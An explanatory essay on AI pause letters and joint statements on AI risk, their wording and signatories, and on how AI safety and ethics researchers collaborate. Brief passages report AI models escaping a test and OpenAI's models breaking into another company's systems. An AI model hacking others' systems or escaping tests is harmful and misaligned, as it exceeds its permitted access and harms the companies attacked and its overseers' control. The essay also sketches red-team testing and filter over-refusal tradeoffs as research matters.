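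Soares's choice is easy to defend, since the letter asks for *at least* six months and someone who wants a much longer pause can sign it without contradiction. Another defence comes from Mowshowitz, who expected a six-month pause to have little direct effect, because companies could keep gathering data and improving their existing models, but valued it as practice. Rival companies often fail to coordinate because none trusts the others to do so, and a first pause would show that they could. This is a good argument for an actual pause but a weaker defence of the letter, because if companies ignore this request without serious consequences, they may learn that they can ignore the next one too.

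Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell thought the institute was worried about the wrong dangers. All three had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper on the harms of large language models, which the letter cites among twelve works as evidence of "profound risks". Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged". Mitchell told Reuters that the letter treated questionable ideas as given and promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters, and that not everyone has the privilege of ignoring present harms.

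The institute's staff replied that they took discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers seriously and had supported laws and official guidance against them. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that both short-term and long-term risks deserved attention. These replies address the charge of neglect but only partly address Mitchell's complaint about priorities. The letter mentions propaganda and lost jobs, but its one urgent request concerned systems that did not yet exist, and granting it would have left every harmful product on the market.

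Mowshowitz disliked the same mixture for a different reason. He thought job losses and extinction call for very different responses, and he wished the institute had kept them apart. Still, he believed it had combined them on purpose, because a pause in training was the one readily available step that would prepare for both. He was also uneasy about the letter's demand that developers be confident of a powerful system's positive effects before they build it. No new technology with a large effect on society could easily meet that standard, so it comes close to a ban, and he thought people who want a ban should ask for one openly. He was glad overall that the letter existed, and glad that its supporters had spoken up without worrying about a unilateralist's curse.

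Another researcher whose work the letter cites, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, told Reuters that AI did not need to reach human-level intelligence to make climate change or nuclear war more dangerous. Tegmark answered that citing researchers implies only that they endorse the particular sentence, not the whole letter. But the sentence that cites her is about AI "with human-competitive intelligence", and her point was that the risk doesn't depend on that. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whose work the letter also cites, stood by it.

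Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also said that an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, and that it would not do so "for some time". Mitchell, who agreed with Altman about little else, also found it unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute suggested in its FAQs that this could be measured by the amount of computation in a training run, but it did not propose a number there. Mowshowitz thought such objections unreasonable for a text of a page and a half. He argued that people who sign only once every detail is settled will never coordinate on anything. His argument is fair for an early appeal, but companies can't comply with a limit, and outsiders can't check whether they do, until someone defines it.

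Some critics feared the letter would make the race worse. Bill Gates did not think asking one group to pause would solve the problem. The institute replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up and that nobody wins by building a system they can't control. In an online discussion, one commenter worried about a backlash among AI developers, who might rush harder if they thought legislators were coming after them. Another replied that the industry researchers he had talked to generally agreed safety was very important. Reiner suggested the opposite effect, that the letter gave cautious companies an excuse. Either effect is possible, but the evidence for both is people's impressions.

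### The Effective Altruism Forum debate

In September 2023, as the proposed six months came to an end, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about pausing AI. According to Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), all the participants thought AI was dangerous and many had signed the letter, but the organisers couldn't find anyone to argue for the six-month pause it requested. Alexander describes the letter as a watered-down compromise between different positions, which people signed to show support for one of them. He sorts the views on a pause, including opposition to any pause, into five positions.

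| Position | Proposal | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Companies stop now, for six months or somewhat longer | Little will have changed when the pause ends |
| Surgical pause | The leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for almost as long as their lead over rivals lasts | They may not recognise the moment or know the size of their lead |
| Regulatory pause | Developers stop until an agency can examine new frontier models | A sufficiently capable system might deceive the agency |
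| Total stop | Governments hold back advanced AI for as long as they can | Better chips and methods will eventually let people train such a system on an ordinary computer |
| No pause | Development continues at its current rate | Today's well-behaved models may give false reassurance about later ones |

There were several arguments against the simple pause. Most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare before training their next large models anyway. Chips would also keep improving during a pause, so companies could then make one large jump instead of several small steps. Small steps are probably safer, because researchers can find faults in fairly simple systems before they face powerful ones. Finally, the companies that cared most about safety would be the most likely to comply and would lose ground to the rest.

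A pause would give researchers more time to learn how to control AI. But they learn more from advanced models, so some participants wanted to save the pause for later. Suppose Western companies are about to build a dangerous system and China is two years behind. Under this "surgical" approach, the companies should pause for just under two years, to give researchers as much time as possible without losing their lead.

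Nora Belrose opposed all of these plans. She predicted that researchers who cared least about safety would move to laboratories in countries that had not paused, that companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, and that when to end the pause would become a culture war. In the comments on her post, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she added that she would oppose even a successful global pause, since a global government strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. David Manheim, who wanted a regulatory pause, answered that most treaties do some good without fully succeeding and that none had yet led to global tyranny. He cited the bans on human cloning and ozone-depleting gases.

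Manheim came to think that most of the disagreement was about predictions, not values. People who expected AI systems to turn out safe opposed a pause, and he believed most of the others were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. He also found that many opponents were arguing against something the supporters hadn't proposed. Both findings suggest that the sides might move closer with time, but they also help explain why the letter left its supporters without an obvious next step. They could all sign a request for a six-month pause, but beyond that some wanted a regulator, others a well-timed pause much later, and others a total stop.

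### What changed afterwards

Six months after the letter, Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, wrote that companies and consumers had only adopted AI faster. In a press release marking the same anniversary, the Future of Life Institute (2023) quoted Aguirre's complaint that AI companies acknowledged the potential need for a pause but were "unable or unwilling" to say when or how it might happen. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It may well have trained nothing larger than GPT-4 during the six months the letter asked for, but given what Altman had said about its plans, that would not show that the letter had any effect.

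Tegmark nevertheless considered the letter a success. He told MIT Technology Review, in *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023), that the goal had been to shift the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme, so that people felt safe expressing concern about AI. He thought this had worked, but that companies were going "full steam ahead" and the United States still had no meaningful regulation. Some signatories had told Struckman and Kupiec in April that they wanted attention more than a pause, so Tegmark was not simply inventing this goal after the letter's main request had failed.

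There is good evidence that the letter changed what people talked about in the spring of 2023. News organisations around the world reported on it, and politicians and well-known researchers had to say whether they agreed. Perilli thought nothing else would have attracted as much attention from journalists and regulators.

It is harder to establish whether the letter caused a lasting change in opinion. ChatGPT had come out four months earlier and GPT-4 a week before the date on the letter, and both would have made people think about AI anyway. The Future of Life Institute's press release cited a poll finding that 80% of Americans did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. A single poll can't show that opinion had changed, let alone that the letter had changed it. Surveys with the same questions just before and after publication would be much better evidence.

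The same problem affects claims about governments. The institute pointed out in its FAQs that the Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked the US Federal Trade Commission, the same week as the letter, to stop new GPT releases. The center's president was a signatory, and a legal complaint usually takes more than a few days to prepare, so the two actions probably had a common cause. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, is a better example because the connection is direct, though modest. According to the institute, the agency used the letter to urge its member states to move faster on its principles for AI ethics.

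The British government put Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the letter, in charge of its AI taskforce, and later in 2023 it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Hogarth's appointment shows that signing did not disqualify someone from an important post, but not that the letter led to the taskforce or the summit. Establishing that would require ministers or officials to explain what had persuaded them, and they might credit whichever influence was easiest to remember.

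Reiner believed that the companies had slowed down a little but admitted that it was "impossible to know". The investor Reid Hoffman called the letter virtue signalling and saw no real effect.

The March 2023 letter asked companies to pause voluntarily, with a government moratorium as the fallback. By September the Future of Life Institute's main demand was for governments to compel them. Tegmark wanted a forced pause and was lobbying for an agency like the one that approves drugs in the United States. The institute also called for registration of large stocks of computing power, rigorous audits, and licences that developers could get only by proving that their systems were safe.

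In its newsletter a year after the letter, the Future of Life Institute (2024) acknowledged that no pause had happened but claimed an "unbelievable amount of progress and momentum". The same issue celebrated the European Parliament's adoption of the AI Act. The institute attributed the Act, the most substantial law that might be credited to the letter, to "years of dedication and hard work", most of them before March 2023.

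## How does the wording of a joint statement decide who signs it?

Sam Altman and Bill Gates both criticised the pause letter of March 2023. Two months later, both signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. Unlike the letter, the statement contained no specific demand. Campaigners have since published several more joint statements, which vary a great deal in how strong their demands are and in who signed them.

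### Four statements compared

| Statement | Demand and conditions | Stated reason | Prominent signatories | Missing from the prominent names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk a global priority; no conditions | Extinction | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Meta's leaders |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it | A list that runs from economic obsolescence to extinction | Hinton and Bengio; Steve Bannon; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Prince Harry | The heads of frontier AI companies |
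| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development; no set pace or date | AI may advance faster than people can understand or control it | Anthropic's chief executive; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta | Altman; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; staff of Elon Musk's xAI |
| Team Human, October 2026 | A global slowdown through international agreements; no conditions | AI is moving faster than people's ability to control it | YouTube creators such as Mark Rober and Kurzgesagt | AI researchers and company staff |

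Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement agree that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge University, suggested a single sentence because he thought it would win broader agreement than a longer letter. According to the Center's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers hoped that a short text would help. The signatories listed in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include executives from five companies or laboratories, AI professors at Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia.

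DW pointed out in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* that the one-sentence statement didn't propose a way to reduce the risk or say who should be responsible for reducing it. This probably made it easier for the heads of rival companies to sign, since none of them had to take on a duty or give anything up.

The Future of Life Institute launched its much stronger statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* reported more than 800 public figures among the first signatories. The *Statement on Superintelligence* later passed 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition that the campaign group Ekō ran. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open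 letter about AI safety. But the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), doesn't list the head of any frontier AI company as a signatory.

Team Human, the newest of the four, aims at the general public. The campaign began on 3 October 2026 with support from the Center for AI Safety, which had written its own 2023 sentence mainly for experts and will deliver Team Human's signatures to legislators. The creators who have joined have more than 300 million subscribers between them, but as Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) warns, that is not a count of signatures or of separate people. The creators quoted in Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* have different reasons for signing. Lindsay Nikole wants to protect the environment, Jenny Hoyos wants to fight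 misinformation, and the maker of the channel Joseph's Machines was alarmed that AI models had escaped a test and hacked a company.

Signature totals are a poor way to compare the four statements. Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign Pacing the Frontier, so it was bound to get far fewer signatures than a petition open to the public. People who sign one statement and refuse another are better evidence of how wording matters. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, rejected the superintelligence statement as counterproductive but signed Pacing the Frontier nine months later. By then he worked at OpenAI, and OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's systems, so the softer wording may not be the only reason he signed.

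### The arithmetic of a longer or stronger text

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a draft statement has five clauses, that each clause is acceptable to 90% of people, and that their opinions of the different clauses are independent. The share who accept the whole text is then

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or about 59%. With ten such clauses it falls to about 35%.

People's opinions on different clauses are rarely independent. If a statement has five clauses and the same 10% of people reject every one, 90% will accept the whole text. If a different 10% reject each clause, only half will. Bannon and Bernie Sanders make opposite demands on China, which suggests that a coalition spanning the political parties has to worry about the second possibility. Each extra principle gives somebody another reason to refuse, though groups sometimes endorse a whole set, as the supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*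 (2026) did.

Adding reasons to a statement deters far fewer signatories than adding demands, because a signatory has to accept only one reason but every demand. If each of five reasons independently persuades 20% of people, about 67% will have at least one reason to sign (1 − 0.8⁵). The superintelligence statement fits this pattern, with a long list of worries in an introduction and one demand with two conditions in the statement itself.

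A second illustration concerns the strength of the demand. Let s measure strength from 0, for a text that asks for nothing, to 1, for the most drastic demand anyone would support. Each of 100 people has a limit and will sign any text whose strength does not exceed it. If their limits are spread evenly over the scale, the number who sign is

N(s) = 100(1 − s)

An organiser who wants both a strong demand and many names might try to maximise the product of the two:

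s × N(s) = 100s(1 − s)

A statement's strength, s, multiplied by its number of signers is highest at s = 0.5, where 50 people sign and the product is 25. A weak text with s = 0.2 attracts 80 people and a strong one with s = 0.8 attracts only 20, but the product is 16 for both.

The best strength depends on whom the organiser is asking. If the 100 people all work for AI companies and their limits are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, the product peaks at s = 0.3. So an organiser who badly wants company employees to sign has to ask for less. Maximising the product is also only one possible aim, and a campaigner who needs a particular law gains little from a popular statement that doesn't mention it.

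Polls offer a rough check on the idea that weaker demands get more support. In a Future of Life Institute poll reported by Hardin, 73% of Americans supported robust regulation of AI, and 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The difference is in the expected direction but isn't large. However, Team Human cites a September 2026 poll in which 68% of voters backed both a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, which sounds like a stronger demand than the one with 64% support. The questions and dates differ, and people may have become more worried between the polls, so we can't tell from them how quickly support falls as a demand gets stronger.

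### What the arithmetic leaves out

Every signature has equal weight in the model, but readers care more about some than others. A company head's warning that the company's product might kill everyone is more newsworthy than another thousand names on a petition. This gives a few people a lot of influence over a draft. If an organiser thinks one chief executive's signature matters as much as those of 10,000 members of the public, it makes sense to weaken a clause to get it, even if many of the others would have signed the stronger version.

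People also sign texts that they partly reject. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi did so with the pause letter, and Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky's colleague, had milder reservations about the superintelligence statement. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, Soares would have written a different text but did not want small differences to keep him from supporting this one. A commenter on the same post thought the prohibition should also cover human-level AI, because he expected that such a system could become superintelligent simply by running on more hardware, but he had signed anyway. In the model, both signatures mean only that the text was below the person's limit. In practice, such a signatory may ask for something else right after signing.

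The model also assumes that nobody refuses a text for being too weak and that making a demand milder never loses anyone. Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it was too weak. Ball's response to the superintelligence statement is a counterexample to the second assumption, if he described his own views correctly. He said he would have stayed silent if the text had declared that people should never build superintelligence. He objected to the "until proven safe" condition because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed that the organisers added the condition as a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have kept quiet.

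Ball and Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, also disagreed about whether a demand needs a plan. Ball thought that spelling out how to enforce the prohibition would produce a proposal that was unpleasant to sign, such as one for a global authority with almost unchecked power. Tegmark replied that people had rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to implement. The writer Scott Alexander defended vague statements as a way for people to learn that others share their concern before working out a policy. That order seems reasonable for a first statement, but it is a problem if the signatories later find that they agreed only because the policy had not been written down.

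Finally, people may disagree about how strong a demand is. Mowshowitz ranked the superintelligence statement between the 2023 sentence and the pause letter in strength, because it would leave ordinary AI alone. He added that anyone who thinks superintelligence is many years away should expect the prohibition to have little effect on development for now. But an engineer who expects to build superintelligence in two years would read the same statement as a demand to stop work almost at once. The conditions attached to the prohibition allow still more readings. Stuart Russell, who signed, told the institute that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures, even though the text calls for a prohibition. The definition of superintelligence also varies. The statement's introduction describes systems that outperform all humans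 on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release says "most cognitive tasks", a lower bar that would bring the prohibition into force sooner.

### A request for tools, not a slowdown

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) makes its argument in about 150 words. The leading AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. That could speed up progress until nobody understands or controls the resulting systems. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Someone can accept all of this and still think that AI development should continue at full speed today.

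Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributes the letter's wide support to three choices. The organisers asked for preparation instead of immediate action, and they wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause" or "slowdown". They also did not spell out the threat to human existence, so people with very different estimates of the danger could sign. He thought the organisers had said about as much as they could without losing signatories.

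Comments from signatories support his explanation. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "[t]o survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight any pause that threatened to last forever. Others doubted that the tools would work well. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach is better than panic in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

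The letter had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July 2026, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later, and Diario TI found 1,386 on 6 October, so more than 80% of the October total had signed before publication. The organisers, who included the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, must have collected names privately beforehand, which would have spared employees the risk of going first.

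Mowshowitz also reproduces Andrew Trask's count of signatures from the three companies that supplied most of them. Trask compared the number of names on the website with each company's employee count on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

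These shares are rough. Some of the employees who didn't sign may never have seen the letter, and others may have been afraid to sign or may have disagreed with it. Senior people signed at a much higher rate than the rest, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the organisers had concentrated on them. The Indian Express, in *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, also reported signatures from staff at Microsoft, the French company Mistral, and Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI staff founded.

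OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said AI development might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its research on AI systems that improve themselves pointed to the need for such tools. Meta, whose chief scientist had signed, declined to comment to CNN.

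### How the press read it

CNN's report, Gold (2026), *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, opened by saying that top staff had "urged the US government to slow the pace" of AI development. The trade publication MediaPost, in *AI Developers Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026), summarised the statement in almost the same words. Two months later, AFP's *Doomsday tech* reported that the employees had asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown. Other journalists were more careful. Shivam, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, wrote that the statement was not a call to pause and did not propose slowing today's models. Stan and The Decoder made the same distinction.

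CNN's version presented people like Sawyer as supporters of a policy they doubted, but the mistake is easy to understand. Nobody needs an international effort to speed AI up, so in practice a tool for pacing it would be used to slow it down. Several signatories said openly that they wanted a slowdown, and on the day of the letter Altman suggested in a podcast interview that it might be time for one.

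Opponents read the letter the same way. *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, published in Dossier, quotes the phrase "deliberately pace" and adds "slow down" in brackets after it. The article argues that nobody could verify whether China was keeping to an agreement, so only the United States would slow down. This is a serious objection to signing a treaty now, but a weaker one to the letter, because the tools its signatories want developed include ways to check on other countries.

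Careful wording therefore gives signatories only limited protection. Mowshowitz drew a similar lesson from the pause letter, which he declined to sign but was glad to see at the time. By 2025 he thought he had been wrong to welcome it, because opponents had spent years using it to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, as if all of them had wanted an immediate pause.

### Does so modest a request commit anyone?

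Soares thought that Pacing the Frontier was "decent by the standards of 2024" but still played down the danger. Mowshowitz reproduces his clause-by-clause comments and replies to them. Soares compared the opening, that a better future "is not guaranteed", to engineers introducing a bridge that may well collapse by praising the commutes it could offer. He suspected that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean models that escape from tests and hack companies, while many signatories would mean machines that replace humanity. He also doubted that security measures and oversight could contain an AI that was rapidly improving itself. He would have preferred the statement to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

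Mowshowitz agreed that the organisers should have been able to write that, since "may" already made the sentence cautious, but he thought the word "stop" would have lost them many signatures. He also accepted that the phrase about emerging risks was ambiguous, and thought this was deliberate and wise. Soares was glad that the statement existed, so they disagreed mostly about how much the organisers gave up to get a long list of names. They gave up a lot if legislators conclude that AI companies have a security problem that ordinary security can fix, but if the letter gets legislators to start work on coordination, they can learn about the larger danger later.

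As written, the letter commits its signatories to very little. It is addressed to the government, sets no deadline, and doesn't describe the circumstances in which anyone should slow down. A company could endorse it and keep training models as fast as before without contradicting itself. Tim Fist, a policy researcher, noted that the letter doesn't specify the interventions or offer legislators conclusive evidence of the danger. Mowshowitz agreed but thought adding either would have been a serious mistake.

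But the letter does make some later positions awkward. Ball wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent. After saying so in public, he could hardly oppose all planning later. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. He wanted them to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Doing that work would have been a better test of the companies' commitment, because they could have started the next day.

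Readers of Mowshowitz's commentary disagreed about whether the letter would influence the government. One, who sometimes talks to policymakers, found such letters very useful because officials don't know which AI issues matter, and a credible public signal helps them justify acting. Another thought that open letters from employees work when they pressure the employees' own managers, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return as chief executive. He expected this letter to fail because the US government does not want to hand decisions about a military technology to international bodies, and he noted that physicists who opposed nuclear weapons had little influence.

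OpenAI's two-week halt in training its latest models in August is poor evidence of the letter's influence. OpenAI had a separate reason to stop, because its models had attacked another company, and the signatories had asked for international coordination, not a pause by one company. By October, Team Human was citing the letter to support its own campaign. On its website, it correctly says that more than 1,300 company employees have asked the government to make a slowdown possible, and then asks visitors to demand a slowdown.

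## How do researchers who disagree work on shared problems?

People who do research together have to agree on a question, a method and what would count as an answer, so their disagreements come up much sooner than they would if they were only signing a joint statement. AI safety and AI ethics researchers argued in public over the pause letter, and since then at least three studies have examined how far apart the two groups are in their ordinary work.

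Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined 29 technical research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction. They noticed that most of the relevant work also bears on smaller safety and ethics problems, and they welcomed this overlap because it could lead to collaborations. They also explained how an ethics problem might grow into an existential one. Unfair or unaccountable AI systems rarely endanger anyone's life today, but if such systems become far more powerful, governing them badly could threaten everyone, much as a badly governed institution can threaten public safety now. If they are right, a researcher who works out how to hold a company responsible for biased hiring software may also be helping to reduce the risk of extinction.

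### How separate are the two fields?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety or ethics. They kept the papers that matched at least one keyword from their lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

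They then gave each paper a score:

score = safety keywords matched / all keywords matched

A paper that scores 1 is "pure" safety, one that scores 0 is "pure" ethics, and the rest are mixed. The safety and ethics groups each had about 45% of the papers, and the mixed group had under 10%. Roytburg and Miller scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers, and analysed the 4,564 who had written at least two.

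Researchers found that 83.1% of collaborations in AI safety and AI ethics stay within one field. The figure is 73.5% for collaborations involving safety researchers and 68.2% for those involving ethics researchers. Both are lower than the overall figure because a collaboration between the fields counts in each field's figure but only once in the total.

There are good reasons not to read the 83.1% figure as a measure of how much the two groups avoid each other.

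The study itself labels 51% of the authors in its network as mixed, which doesn't look much like two closed camps. The scoring method also makes co-authors look alike, because any paper they share counts toward both their scores. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, since that paper would have to be pure safety and pure ethics at once. Yet about 17% of the collaborations cross the divide, so the calculation must have assigned mixed authors to one side or the other. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this doesn't remove the problem, because shuffled labels don't make co-authors look alike.

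Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors that connect people in the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% lie on 88%. (The abstract gives the second figure for 5% of papers, but the results table is about authors.) They conclude that contact between the fields is fragile. With shuffled labels, however, the top 5% still lie on 86% of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people who connect the whole network, and losing them would probably disrupt contact within each field too.

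The share of author pairs that a short chain can connect is better evidence of a gap. Chains of five steps or fewer connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. The separation is moderate, and the scoring method may account for part of it.

Roytburg and Miller think two arguments keep the fields apart. One is the ethicists' complaint that work on catastrophic risk diverts attention, money and talent from AI ethics. The other is that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague for engineers to build into a model. Ethics researchers can answer the second complaint by proposing something measurable. The first is harder to settle because it depends on whether funders who stopped funding work on catastrophic risk would give the money to AI ethics instead, and they might not.

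### Four forms of engagement

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied the content of papers rather than their authorship. They took 1,775 ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so they drew 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and the work of 35 prominent laboratories and researchers.

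A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, which is how directly it addresses the other field's positions, and on integration, which is how far it combines the concerns of both fields. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high on each scale gives four forms of engagement.

| Form | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
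| Radical confrontation: rejecting the other field's view of the problem | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Disengagement: leaving the other field's arguments alone | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence: placing both sets of concerns side by side | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging: facing disagreements while working on a joint problem | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

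Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but its huge share is weaker evidence of refusal than it seems, because the scores can't distinguish refusal from ordinary specialisation. A paper on errors in facial recognition counts as disengaged if it never mentions superintelligence, and most scientific papers don't discuss most neighbouring fields.

The smaller counts are also uncertain. The two researchers checked every paper the model had first placed in one of the three rare forms, but only 100 of the disengaged ones. Even if all 100 were labeled correctly, as many as 3% of the disengaged papers, or about 100 papers, could plausibly belong elsewhere. Reclassifying them could greatly increase the number of bridging papers, though these would still be rare.

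Confrontation can expose whose evidence a field takes seriously, and disengagement lets people get on with their work. Coexistence allows groups to take a common position with regulators without first settling their arguments, but problems that belong to both fields may go unaddressed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more critical bridging, but they don't claim that it suits every dispute.

They also distinguish three things to bridge: communities, by connecting researchers and institutions; worldviews, by examining the moral and political values behind each field; and problems, by finding questions that both fields need to answer. They studied only the third. They think merging the communities might not be feasible, because the fields have different priorities and funders. It might also be undesirable, because two communities that think independently can notice different things.

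Bridging papers are mostly about values. About 31% of them deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. They typically apply a safety method, such as training a model to maximise a reward, to an ethics question, such as whose values the reward should represent. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with making models robust against attack, a subject of 20% of the disengaged papers. Researchers seem to combine the fields when they discuss what AI systems should do, but not when they build safeguards.

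### Disagreements about evidence

One survey suggests that researchers are divided more by their methods than by their estimates of danger. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a professional body that covers both fields. The survey and interviews were about research on human beings, such as interviews, experiments and field studies of people who use AI.

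Participants rated four risks, including human extinction, biased decisions and the loss of skills. Technical researchers, governance researchers and "sociotechnical" researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it, largely agreed on how serious each was. They disagreed more about how to study them. In the study's statistical model, sociotechnical researchers rated human methods 0.74 points more useful than alternatives such as automated tests when a harm was serious and already happening. Technical researchers also favored human methods, but by 0.32 points less. They reported the least collaboration with other disciplines.

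In interviews, one technical researcher said they suspected that qualitative evidence was easier to manipulate than numbers, while a sociotechnical researcher blamed an "obsession with scaling" for the low standing of small, careful studies. A woman in a theoretical group said she avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as women's work.

Cost can also affect which methods researchers use. One participant designed a $300,000 experiment on people but abandoned it after losing a grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Even a researcher who prefers human studies may therefore end up running automated tests.

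Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably leaves out the people most sceptical of human research. People who attend a conference on both safety and ethics may also be unusually willing to work with the other field. Even there, one interviewee thought the attempts to bridge the two fields "didn't quite work this year", and another said the safety groups had the "money and presence". Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", in which researchers add a poorly designed study of people to make their work look better founded.

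### A shared problem: testing a model before release

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety doubt that current tests measure what they are supposed to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a complaint from AI ethics that many benchmarks, or standard tests, lack a definition of what they measure. They also cite a finding from AI safety that tools meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true may instead detect whether the sentence contains a word such as "not". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh regard a joint account of what tests can establish as the largest opportunity for bridging the two fields.

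Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot. Safety researchers would probably try to get it to help build a weapon, test whether it deceives them and look for ways around its safeguards. Ethics researchers would probably check whether it serves some groups of users worse than others, where its training data came from and whether people can challenge its decisions. A company that did only one set of checks could easily miss a serious fault.

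The two sets of criteria can also conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic speech have biased models against marginalised groups. The following example illustrates the dilemma with invented numbers for two filters that block dangerous requests.

| | Strict filter | Loose filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests that get through | 1% | 5% |
| Harmless requests refused, speakers of the majority dialect | 1% | 0.5% |
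| Harmless requests refused, speakers of a minority dialect | 4% | 1% |

A safety researcher would choose the strict filter, since a single dangerous answer might cause a disaster. An ethics researcher might object that this filter refuses harmless requests from minority speakers four times as often as from everyone else. If researchers in the two fields test filters separately, each group will recommend one the other finds unacceptable.

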